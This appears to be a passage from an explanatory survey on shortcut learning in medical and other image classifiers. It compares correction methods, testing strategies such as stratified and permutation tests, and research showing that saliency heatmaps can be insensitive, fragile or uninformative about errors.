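| Squares, both classes | 1.8 | **88.3** | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, one class | 12.0 | 78.0 | **81.0** | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, both classes | 7.3 | **51.2** | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, one class | 1.0 | **84.4** | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, both classes | 38.2 | 52.1 | **55.8** | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
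| Blond, one class | 40.6 | **67.9** | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, both classes | 9.2 | 45.9 | **68.7** | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, one class | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | **75.6** | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | **70.8** |

Delzer and Bender count P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD as explanation-based methods. CFKD had the best worst-group accuracy in four of the nine tests, and RR-ClArC had the best in three. Across all nine tests, worst-group accuracy averaged 63.4% for CFKD and 60.5% for RR-ClArC, compared with 48.4% for Group DRO and 35.8% for last-layer retraining. P-ClArC averaged 47.9%, slightly less than Group DRO, so explanation-based methods as a whole don't have a clear advantage. CFKD looks stronger on Delzer and Bender's main measure, average accuracy over the four groups, where it came first in six tests.

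Even the best correction often left a serious fault. Each task has only two possible answers, so 51.2% accuracy on the worst group of smiling pictures is about as good as guessing. On one version of Camelyon17, CFKD lowered accuracy on the worst group. Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why, partly because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the altered tissue pictures were realistic.

The conditions may also have favoured CFKD. Its teacher was a network trained on data without the misleading cue, rather than a human expert. The other methods had true group labels but no such teacher. Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although it is normally used to train a network from the start. They also retrained the last layer on pictures the network had already seen, whereas the inventors of last-layer retraining recommend new ones. In most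 cases the network already labelled those pictures perfectly, so there was little left to correct. Both authors also work on CFKD, as the 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues shows, so this isn't an independent test of the winning method.

The results were less encouraging when the group labels came from SpRAy. In four of the nine tests, Delzer and Bender got no usable labels from it. In one version of the smiling pictures, only six of the 30 pictures that SpRAy assigned to a small group belonged there. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy on this version fell from 32.6% to 12.6%. On Follicles it fell from 66.7% to 45.8%, below that of the uncorrected network.

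Automatic grouping almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on plots of the results. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same groups. This weakens the argument that inspection reveals unsuspected shortcuts, although groups of ten pictures are a severe test. SpRAy also grouped some faces by background colour and some tissue pictures by a black bar. These may have been real shortcuts that nobody had planned, but they had no labels to check this.

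The small groups also made it hard to choose the best corrected network. With two validation pictures, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a network that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time. Anyone who tries dozens of settings will probably find one that gets both right by luck. With P-ClArC on one version of the blond pictures, the setting that did best on the validation pictures didn't do best on the test pictures. Delzer and Bender could see this only because their test set had 20,260 pictures with known groups, including 165 from the smallest group, and a hospital with ten unusual cases couldn't check its choice this way.

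## The case for trusting a complex classifier on tested performance

People who inspect a classifier's reasons still need to test it. Lapuschkin and colleagues edited pictures to confirm what their heatmaps suggested, and Delzer and Bender needed a large test set with known groups to tell which corrections had worked. If a good test is needed anyway, perhaps it is enough, and a classifier that passes deserves trust even if nobody can state how it reaches its answers.

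### Drugs and doctors

Medicine already relies on many treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, though it is still uncertain why it works. In both cases they relied on evidence that patients benefited.

Defenders of tested performance add that treatments backed by plausible explanations have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually refuted this. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol, which many expected to protect them. More of them developed cancer, and more died, than in the comparison group, and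 the researchers stopped the trial early.

A doctor's judgement can be as opaque as a classifier's. Patients in trials often differ from those in the clinic in age and other illnesses, so a doctor has to judge whether a result applies, often without being able to list everything that influenced the decision. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge is strong because they know almost all the relevant causes. Medicine has no theory that complete, so demanding that kind of explanation from a classifier holds it to a standard that doctors don't meet.

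Insisting on a readable model may also lead to more deaths. Suppose a deep network finds 94 of every 100 cancers and a readable model finds 90. A hospital that chooses the readable model misses four more cancers in every 100. Rudin argues that someone can build a readable model that is just as accurate, in which case the hospital could use it without missing more cancers.

The two sides disagree about a well-known model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Critics see a dangerous error that only inspecting the model would catch, since a hospital might use it to decide who can go home. Defenders reply that the model correctly predicts who will die under the usual care, and that the error would be to use it for a different decision.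 They would use each model only for the exact task it was tested on.

That reply is logically correct, but someone has to notice that the two tasks differ. Held-out accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference, because the held-out patients received the same extra care.

The comparison with drugs also calls for stronger evidence than held-out accuracy. A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, so other differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a difference in outcome. In a held-out test, misleading cues are still correlated with the labels, so a classifier can score well by relying on them. In the equivalent of a drug trial, doctors would use the classifier on new patients and compare the results with standard care. Careful defenders ask for such trials, tests on several datasets, and further checks once the classifier is in use.

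### What makes a process reliable

Durán and Formanek (2018) state this view more precisely in *Grounds for trust*. They write about computer simulations but think much of their argument extends to other uses of computers. They start from processes whose steps no person could follow and check in full, given human limits of time and memory. A deep network is an example. ResNet-50 needs about four billion multiplications to label one picture, which would take a person more than a century at one per second.

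Computational reliabilism holds that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true results. Its proponents borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. People can trust the reliable machine's coffee without knowing how the machine works.

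But reliability depends on the conditions. A machine tested only with soft water may fail in a town with hard water, and a pneumonia network may fail in a hospital with different scanners.

In the traditional form of reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process is in fact reliable, whether or not anyone has shown that it is. Durán and Formanek add a stricter demand, that researchers must also have reasons to think their methods of establishing reliability are reliable. They name four sources of such evidence, which carry over to classifiers with varying success:

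- Verification and validation together form one source. Verification checks that a program correctly computes the mathematical model behind it. For a classifier, this can catch programming mistakes, but there is no established theory of what a cat looks like in pixels against which to check the network. Validation compares results with measurements of the real world and asks whether the accuracy is good enough under the conditions of intended use. Most of the case for a classifier has to rest on this.
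- Robustness analysis checks whether several different models agree. With classifiers, agreement may only mean that they learned the same shortcut, as happened with the simple and complex COVID-19 models.
- A history of successes and failures helps if the new pictures resemble the old ones.

- Expert knowledge is weak by itself, because one expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

Their stricter demand matters most for classifiers. A held-out test is itself a method of establishing reliability, so on their account people need a reason to think it shows how well the classifier will perform in use.

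### Explanation as a means to something else

Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, summarises a 2020 paper of the same name by the philosopher Maya Krishnan. Krishnan argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified belief or avoiding discrimination. Treating the lack of interpretability as the problem rules out, for no good reason, any other methods that would achieve those aims.

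The argument for trusting tested performance is convincing for some aims. Someone who worries that a skin-cancer classifier does worse on dark skin can measure its accuracy on dark skin. The argument is less convincing when the aim is to find a shortcut that nobody suspects, because it isn't obvious what to measure.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion about health care. They describe how current explanation methods fail and can lead to bad decisions about individual patients. Until better methods exist, they recommend rigorous validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and they warn against requiring explainability for clinical use.

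Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem if it threatens a model's ability to work on new patients or the quality of the decisions clinicians make with it. Better testing can address the first concern directly, but the second also depends on how people respond to the model. The amount of human control matters too. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

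### Equal scores, different classifiers

The main objection to relying on tests is that an ordinary test set contains the same shortcuts as the training set. *Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection of Microsatellite Instability*, a review of models for bowel-cancer slides, describes a bias that affects an entire dataset, including the test data, and may be hard to detect.

Another difficulty is underspecification, which means that the training data and the held-out score don't determine which of many different classifiers training will produce. Suppose that in the cow and camel collection, shape and background each indicate the right animal 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only the background and one that uses only the shape will both score 95% on held-out pictures. In the zoo, the background classifier scores 50%, while the shape classifier still scores 95%. Since the held-out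 score is the same for both, an accident of training may decide which one people get.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained several networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks had the same design and training data, and differed only in random choices made during training. They performed almost equally well on ordinary held-out photographs, but their performance varied much more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

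If a company retrains its network, even with the same program and pictures, the new network may behave differently from the old one in a new clinic, so tests of the old network are only weak evidence about the new one. But the researchers found the differences between networks by testing them on pictures from another camera, without explaining any network's decisions. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of ordinary held-out tests rather than of testing in general.

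### Tests that separate the cue from the label

External validation tests a classifier on pictures from a different source, such as another hospital. It can reveal a shortcut that nobody identified in advance, because changing the source alters many cues at once, but it misses shortcuts that work on pictures from both sources. Researchers used it to expose the weakness of the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks.

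Stratified testing divides the test pictures into groups and measures accuracy in each. If group g makes up a share q_g of the pictures and the classifier's accuracy on it is a_g, its overall accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_g q_g\,a_g$$

Listing the groups separately shows that the background rule has 0% accuracy on unusual ground, even though its overall accuracy is 95%. A zoo that knows what share of its pictures falls in each group can also put those shares into the formula to predict the rule's accuracy there, as long as the accuracy within each group stays the same.

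Stratified testing needs enough pictures in each group. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen pictures from a group, one can be 95% confident only that its error rate there is below

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The limit is about 1% with 300 pictures, but 31% with eight. A hospital that wants the 1% limit for each of 24 combinations of sex, age group and scanner needs 7,200 pictures, and some combinations may be too rare to provide 300.

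Researchers can also change the cue and leave the object alone, as in the tests with swapped backgrounds. They then don't have to wait for rare photographs, but they do have to choose which cue to change, and the editing may leave traces that affect the classifier.

### Cancer biomarkers within subgroups

A 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, led by Muhammad Dawood and Fayyaz Minhas at the University of Warwick, applied stratified testing to networks that predict cancer biomarkers from microscope images of tissue. These biomarkers are molecular properties of a tumour, such as mutations, that help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories normally identify them with molecular tests, and a network that could identify them from a routine slide would be faster and cheaper.

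Biomarkers often occur together. In an invented example, 1,000 tumours may have a mutation, and some also have a second property that changes how the tissue looks.

| | Mutation present | Mutation absent |
|---|---|---|
| Second property present | 120 | 80 |
| Second property absent | 40 | 760 |

A network that detects only the second property, and predicts the mutation whenever it finds it, classifies 880 of the 1,000 tumours correctly and has an AUC of 0.83. But it gives every tumour within a row the same score, so its AUC within either row is 0.5, no better than guessing. Accuracy alone would not reveal this in the lower row, where the network is still right 95% of the time because only 5% of the tumours have the mutation.

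The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* gives a real example of this. Mutations in the BRAF gene often occur alongside microsatellite instability, in which short repeated stretches of DNA change in length. A network may predict a BRAF mutation from signs of the instability, which would make it unreliable for tumours that have only one of the two.

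*Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (The Pathologist, 2026) describes a study of data from 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer. Several models had high overall accuracy, but accuracy often fell substantially when the researchers compared only patients who were alike in some related property. Models that predicted microsatellite instability in bowel cancer did worse within groups defined by linked molecular features. Accuracy also fell among patients with the same tumour grade (a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks) or a similar overall number of mutations.

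They also compared the networks with predictions from the grade alone. For certain biomarkers, the networks scored just over 80% and the grade alone about 75%. If guessing scores 50%, the grade alone gives about five sixths of the networks' advantage over guessing. A pathologist who already knows the grade would learn little from a network that mostly recognises it.

The drops in performance within subgroups, together with the strong results from the grade alone, make it likely that much of the accuracy came from related properties. The drops alone don't prove that a network uses a shortcut, because patients who are alike in grade may also be harder to tell apart by legitimate signs, and scores from small groups are uncertain.

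These properties are real features of the tumour, unlike a hospital's metal token. If they usually occur with the biomarker in every hospital, a network that relies on them could pass external validation and still misclassify patients who have the properties without the biomarker, or the reverse. Stratified testing can find this fault. It requires medical knowledge of which properties to compare, but not an explanation of how the network reaches its predictions.

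The researchers recommend both such tests and permutation tests before routine use. One permutation test shuffles the biomarker labels among patients with the same grade and checks whether the network scores better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. If it doesn't, the test provides no evidence that the network detects anything beyond the grade. The researchers consider current models useful for research and for helping to decide which patients to test first, but not as replacements for molecular tests.

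### Ranking possible shortcuts before training

Stratified testing depends on choosing the right groups. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes G-AUDIT, a method that helps choose them by examining the data before anyone trains the classifier. For each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the picture, it measures how well the attribute predicts the label and how well a network can detect the attribute in the picture. An attribute needs both properties to serve as a shortcut.

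The first property is utility, measured by the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

$$\mathrm{MI}(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A)$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty left once the attribute is known. With equal numbers of cows and camels, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the ground, which matches the animal 95% of the time, reduces it to 0.29 bits, so the ground has a utility of 0.71. In the zoo its utility is 0. G-AUDIT also adjusts the figure for chance and for the number of categories.

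The second property is detectability. The researchers train a separate network to predict the attribute from the picture, then measure the mutual information between its predictions and the true values on pictures it hasn't seen. If older patients have more cancer, for example, a network might predict age well just by recognising cancer. So when the disease affects the picture, the researchers train a separate network on the pictures with each label.

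They applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions, with the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the picture | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
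| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The highest-risk attributes describe how someone took the picture, not the patient. The researchers had resized all the pictures to the same size, yet a network could still detect their original height and width, which probably indicate the type of camera or the clinic. Skin colour was fairly detectable but had no utility, so a network would gain nothing by using it as a shortcut to the label. The network could still do worse on some skin colours for other reasons, such as a shortage of training pictures.

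With two equally common labels, a utility of 0.05 corresponds to a mark that matches the label about 63% of the time. Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much harm such a cue could do by stamping an artificial mark on the pictures and varying how often it matched the label in training. They then tested the networks on pictures in which the mark always pointed to the wrong label. When the mark's utility in training equalled that of the three riskiest attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a rough upper limit, because a real cue is harder to detect than a stamp and is unlikely to be wrong every time.

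G-AUDIT lists attributes that a network might use as shortcuts, and further tests have to show whether a trained network uses them. An expert also has to decide which attributes are legitimate evidence, since age may be a sound reason to suspect cancer. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that their method would have automatically found known shortcuts such as watermarks and chest drains, but it can examine only recorded attributes. Nobody had recorded the text tag on the horse photographs, so inspecting heatmaps still had an advantage in that case.

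### Adversarial tests when nobody is attacking

A hospital that expects no attacker has less reason to care about a classifier's accuracy under adversarial noise, because noise from its scanners isn't designed to cause errors. Still, Ford and colleagues found that the distance to the nearest error is closely related to the error rate in random noise, so a network that fails under very faint adversarial noise may also do badly on grainy pictures. But the hospital can measure that directly by adding random noise to test images.

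New equipment is a more serious concern than random noise. A scanner that processes pictures differently may slightly shift thousands of pixel values in a consistent way, and these shifts don't cancel out as random ones do. But they are unlikely to match the worst-case pattern that an adversarial attack looks for, so testing the classifier on pictures from the new scanner gives better evidence of how it will perform there than attacking it does.

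An adversarial search is most useful for finding faults that a random sample would miss. Gilmer and colleagues' attack on their simple sphere network found such faults using only inputs that belonged to the task. The closest equivalent for photographs is to search for the worst combination of changes that could really occur, such as different lighting, angles, backgrounds or file compression. Any failure found this way might also happen when the classifier is in use.

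### What regulators ask for

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that manufacturers test a device on data independent of the training data, report its performance in relevant subgroups of patients, and describe its limitations to users. It also discusses monitoring performance after a device reaches the market, which matters because scanners and patients change. These recommendations are close to what defenders of tested performance ask for, and the guidance doesn't require a model whose every step people can read.

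The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches. Its rules for high-risk systems cover many medical devices. Once these rules apply, Article 13 will require such systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people. Information that helps explain the output is required only where applicable, so the article doesn't require models to be inherently interpretable.

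Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that security measures must address where appropriate. It therefore treats them as a security risk, and doesn't use resistance to them as a test of whether a classifier relies on the right features.

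## Whether explanations reveal wrong reasons to the people who rely on them

An explanation of a classifier's answer helps only if it accurately describes how the classifier reached that answer and people judge better after seeing it. Either condition can fail without the other. A heatmap that marks the lungs may have little to do with how a network reached its diagnosis. A doctor may also accept a wrong diagnosis even when an accurate heatmap shows that the network relied on the wrong part of the X-ray.

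### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple test of whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers leaves it unable to recognise anything. If the heatmap stays the same after this change, it can't be describing what the network learned.

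They tried this on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, and on small networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. They scrambled Inception in 17 stages, from the output back to the input, and computed a new heatmap after each stage. Then they ranked the pixels by importance in the old and new heatmaps and measured how well the rankings agreed.

| Method | What it computes | After scrambling |
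|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much a small change to each pixel would change the score | Heatmap changed |
| Grad-CAM | A coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer | Heatmap changed |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Gradients multiplied by pixel values | Signs changed, but the object's shape stayed visible |
| Guided Backprop | The gradient, with negative values removed at each ReLU on the way back | Almost no change |
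| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | Almost no change |

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the labels instead of the weights. They trained one network on correct labels and another of the same design on shuffled ones. They trained the second until it had memorised more than 95% of its training pictures, but it could only guess on new ones. Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps differed clearly between the two networks. Guided Backprop heatmaps differed somewhat, but those for the network trained on shuffled labels still marked most of the digit, so a person could easily have mistaken them for a sensible explanation.

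The mixed result for gradient times input has a simple cause. The method gives pixel i the importance

$$E_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

where x_i is the pixel's value and S is the score for the label. In a picture of a digit the background is black, with a value of 0, so its importance is 0 for any network. Only the strokes of the digit can light up. Scrambling the weights makes the signs random, but if the display shows only the size of each value, the viewer still sees a digit. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same values as this product in networks of ReLUs without constant terms. Lapuschkin and colleagues used relevance propagation on the horse photographs, but they confirmed what it suggested by editing the pictures.

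Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network and no training data, yet its output looked very similar to some of the heatmaps. They explained the resemblance for a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern stays the same across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges show up even if the weights are random. A viewer who expects the network to use a bird's outline will find such a heatmap convincing.

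### Disputes about the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the pictures used. In a typical ImageNet photograph, one object fills much of the frame, so a heatmap that marks it may look right for a trained network and for a randomized one. The paper therefore used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit next to a geometric shape. One network had learned to name the digit and another the shape. On these pictures, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop marked the object that determined the label, and the heatmaps looked different from those of a randomized network.

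So Guided Backprop can distinguish the object a network uses from one it ignores, at least when the two are side by side. But its failure on ordinary photographs still matters, because if a heatmap would look the same for a network that had learned nothing, its convincing appearance is no evidence of what the trained network has learned.

The choice of measure also matters. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the methods passed fully, and that for some of the others a numerical measure separated the trained network from the scrambled one even though the heatmaps looked much alike. A numerical difference may be enough for a programmer who feeds heatmaps into another program, but a doctor needs to be able to see the difference.

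Passing the test shows that a heatmap depends on the network's weights, but the heatmap may still misrepresent the network's reasons or be no help in catching mistakes.

### Moving the heatmap without changing the label

Invisible noise can also change a heatmap. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for noise that would alter the explanation and leave the answer alone:

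$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\bigl(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\bigr)\quad\text{with the same label for } x \text{ and } x+\delta$$

Here I(x) is the heatmap for picture x, and D measures the difference between two heatmaps. The experiments used 512 ImageNet photographs that the small network SqueezeNet had labelled correctly, three heatmap methods, and budgets of up to 8/255. One version of the attack lowered the importance of the pixels that had mattered most, another moved the heatmap's centre as far as possible, and a third moved the heatmap to a region the researchers had chosen. In one example, the network kept the correct label "trailer truck" while the heatmap moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

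The label stayed the same in every picture and the network's confidence hardly changed, but the heatmaps often changed greatly. Integrated gradients was the most robust method. Even with random noise at 8/255, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. A person would see less change than this figure suggests, because random noise reshuffled the ranking locally and left the heatmap's overall shape much as it was, whereas the attacks changed the shape as well.

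Ghorbani and colleagues found the same weakness in explanations that list the training pictures with the most influence on an answer. They trained the last layer of an Inception network to tell roses from sunflowers. For one photograph of a sunflower, the most influential training pictures at first showed sunflowers and yellow petals. After an invisible change to the photograph, the most influential pictures showed pink and red roses, although the network was even more confident that the photograph showed a sunflower. Across 200 test pictures, an average of only two of the five most influential training pictures stayed in the top five.

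The cause is partly the same adding up of small changes that flips labels. Suppose the score is S = g(w·x), a weighted sum of the n pixel values passed through a curve g. The gradient heatmap is then w multiplied by the slope g′. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the worst direction, the heatmap changes, relative to its original size, by approximately

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|\;\frac{g''}{g'}=\varepsilon m n\,\frac{g''}{g'}$$

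where m is the average size of a weight and g″ measures how fast the slope of the curve changes. The product εmn is the one that Goodfellow and colleagues derived for attacks on labels. The new factor is the curvature. If g is a straight line, g″ is 0 and no noise can alter the heatmap.

A stable explanation does not show that a classifier is stable. For the logistic regression that tells 3s from 7s, a gradient heatmap of the weighted sum shows the same 784 weights for every digit, however much noise someone adds, even though the noise can flip almost every label. Ghorbani and colleagues studied deep networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and found that the direction of noise that changes the heatmap most is nearly unrelated to the direction that changes the label most.

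If the panda example is a reason to distrust a classifier's label, because invisible noise can change it, then these experiments give the same reason to distrust the heatmap used to inspect how the classifier chose that label. Anyone who trusts the heatmap but not the label needs a further reason for treating them differently.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient heatmap correctly shows how sensitive the network is at one exact arrangement of pixels. When noise changes the picture, the network's sensitivity really does change, so the network is fragile and the method works correctly. They don't conclude that heatmaps are meaningless, just as flipped labels don't make networks useless. This is a fair defence of the method, but it does little to help a doctor decide where to take a biopsy. If two X-rays that look identical get the same diagnosis but their heatmaps highlight different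 places, neither place is a dependable guide to why the network made the diagnosis.

People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, as Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) show in *EXIAA*.

### What attribution can't settle

The experiments so far concern particular methods, and someone might hope that a better one would avoid their faults. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that applies to a whole family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular way of dividing a score among the inputs. Two assumptions define the family. A method is complete if the contributions a_i that it assigns add up to the difference between the score for the picture x and the score for a reference picture x̄, such as a black one:

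$$\sum_i a_i=f(x)-f(\bar x)$$

It is linear if its contributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its contributions for each.

An invented example with a single input shows why completeness can mislead. Let b be the brightness of a hospital's marker on an X-ray, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully bright), and compare three ways in which the pneumonia score could depend on it:

| Model | Score at b = 0 | Score at b = 1 | Contribution of the marker | Score at b = 0.9 |
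|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3b − 2b² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 4b(1 − b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

Because the marker is the only input, completeness determines its contribution. The contribution is 1 in the first two models, but slightly dimming the marker lowers the first model's score and raises the second's. In the third model the contribution is 0, although the score depends only on the marker. So a person can't learn from the contribution how the score changes as the marker fades, and a contribution of 0 doesn't mean that the model ignores the marker.

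Bilodeau and colleagues show that methods of this kind can fail to do better than random guessing at such tasks, including the detection of misleading features. Their proof requires a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete. The proof is also about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often trained networks bend like the second and third models.

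They suggest that people first decide exactly what they want to know about the model, then run it repeatedly to find out. In the example, anyone can dim the marker to 0.9 and look at the new score.

A preprint called *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit, which applies to rankings of correlated features. Suppose two cow detectors are equally accurate, but one depends more on grass and the other more on shape. A ranking faithful to each detector puts grass first for one and shape first for the other, so it changes when a company replaces one detector with the other. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave grass and shape unranked. This is a problem for anyone who wants one lasting list of what "the classifier" uses, but a ranking can still be faithful to a particular network until somebody retrains it.

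### Heatmaps at a new hospital

In hospitals, heatmaps are supposed to warn a reader that a particular answer is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* with two networks, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. They trained both on X-rays from the NIH and tested them on new X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a certain finding, such as fluid around the lungs. Between 47% and 66% of the positive answers were wrong, depending on the network and the source of the X-rays.

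The researchers needed a number for how anatomically sensible a heatmap looks. They divided the share of the heatmap inside the chest by the share of the picture that the chest covers:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the heatmap inside the chest}}{\text{share of the picture inside the chest}}$$

If 90% of the heatmap falls in a chest that covers 60% of the picture, E is 1.5. An evenly spread heatmap gives 1. They then calculated the AUC for telling correct positive answers from wrong ones by their E, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For comparison, they did the same with the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold for a positive answer. These are the results for the DenseNet with Grad-CAM heatmaps:

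| X-rays | Heatmap position (E) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, new patients | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

For the transformer, E scored between 0.522 and 0.536. The heatmaps for wrong answers were usually as sensible as those for correct ones. Grad-CAM passed the scrambling test on both networks, so its heatmaps depended on what the networks had learned.

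When the researchers combined E with two measures of confidence in a formula fitted to NIH patients, the formula treated a heatmap concentrated on the chest as a slight sign of error. In Hanoi it was a sign of a correct answer, so adding E made the formula worse there. This reversal probably has more to do with which findings each hospital's X-rays contained than with a change in how the network recognised any one of them, because E was close to useless in both places when findings were considered one at a time. For both networks and all three places, the results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 from adding E.

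A property of the DenseNet helps explain why the heatmaps revealed so little. The network's last step averages its internal maps over the whole picture and takes a weighted sum. The heatmap M, before Grad-CAM removes its negative values, therefore satisfies

$$\sum_{u,v}M(u,v)=HW\,(z-b)$$

where z is the score, b is a constant, and H and W are the height and width of the map. The heatmap is the score spread out over the picture. It isn't a second opinion. It does add the location of the evidence, but a shadow that looks like pneumonia lies in the chest just as pneumonia does, so the location seldom gives a false positive away.

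Chapagai and colleagues summarised each heatmap with one number, E, and had no radiologists look at the heatmaps. A radiologist might notice that a heatmap marks a rib when the finding is in the lung, but E can't show this. Other studies have therefore compared heatmaps with the exact places radiologists mark.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time* describes an early comparison, led by researchers at Harvard, Stanford and New York University, in which seven heatmap methods were consistently worse than radiologists at locating ten conditions on chest X-rays. Chapagai and colleagues reused some of that study's material and found that the brightest point of the DenseNet's heatmap fell inside the marked area for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for the points radiologists chose.

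In 2026, a team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad tested heatmaps from four models that take both pictures and text (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5). According to The New Indian Express, the MICCAI 2026 conference on medical imaging has accepted the study, which Parameswari Krishnamurthy led. The team compared the heatmaps with radiologists' markings in three public collections and in an additional group of patients with a collapsed lung. It also compared the heatmaps with simple anatomical averages, which show where a condition usually appears, a control that earlier comparisons lacked.

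An average of this kind is the same for every patient. Fluid around the lungs, for example, usually collects at the bottom of the chest when a patient stands, so a fixed patch there will overlap with most radiologists' markings. A heatmap that matches the markings no better than the average does may reflect only what the model has learned about the condition in general.

The Russian report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI Has Learned to Draw Beautiful Heatmaps", 2026) states that the team found the models' heatmaps no more accurate than the averages in typical cases. In unusual cases, where the finding was far from its normal place, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma did locate it from the individual X-ray. Typical cases are poor tests because a model can get the right answer without using the individual X-ray, just as it can label a cow correctly by recognizing the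 grass.

Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, told The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. When the team withheld the diagnostic information, the models were worse at locating findings. If he is right, a heatmap in the expected place would result from the diagnosis and couldn't independently support it.

Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Beyond Diagnosis* when they asked GPT-4 to locate findings. The model did well on conditions with a fixed place in the body but had difficulty with those that can appear in many places.

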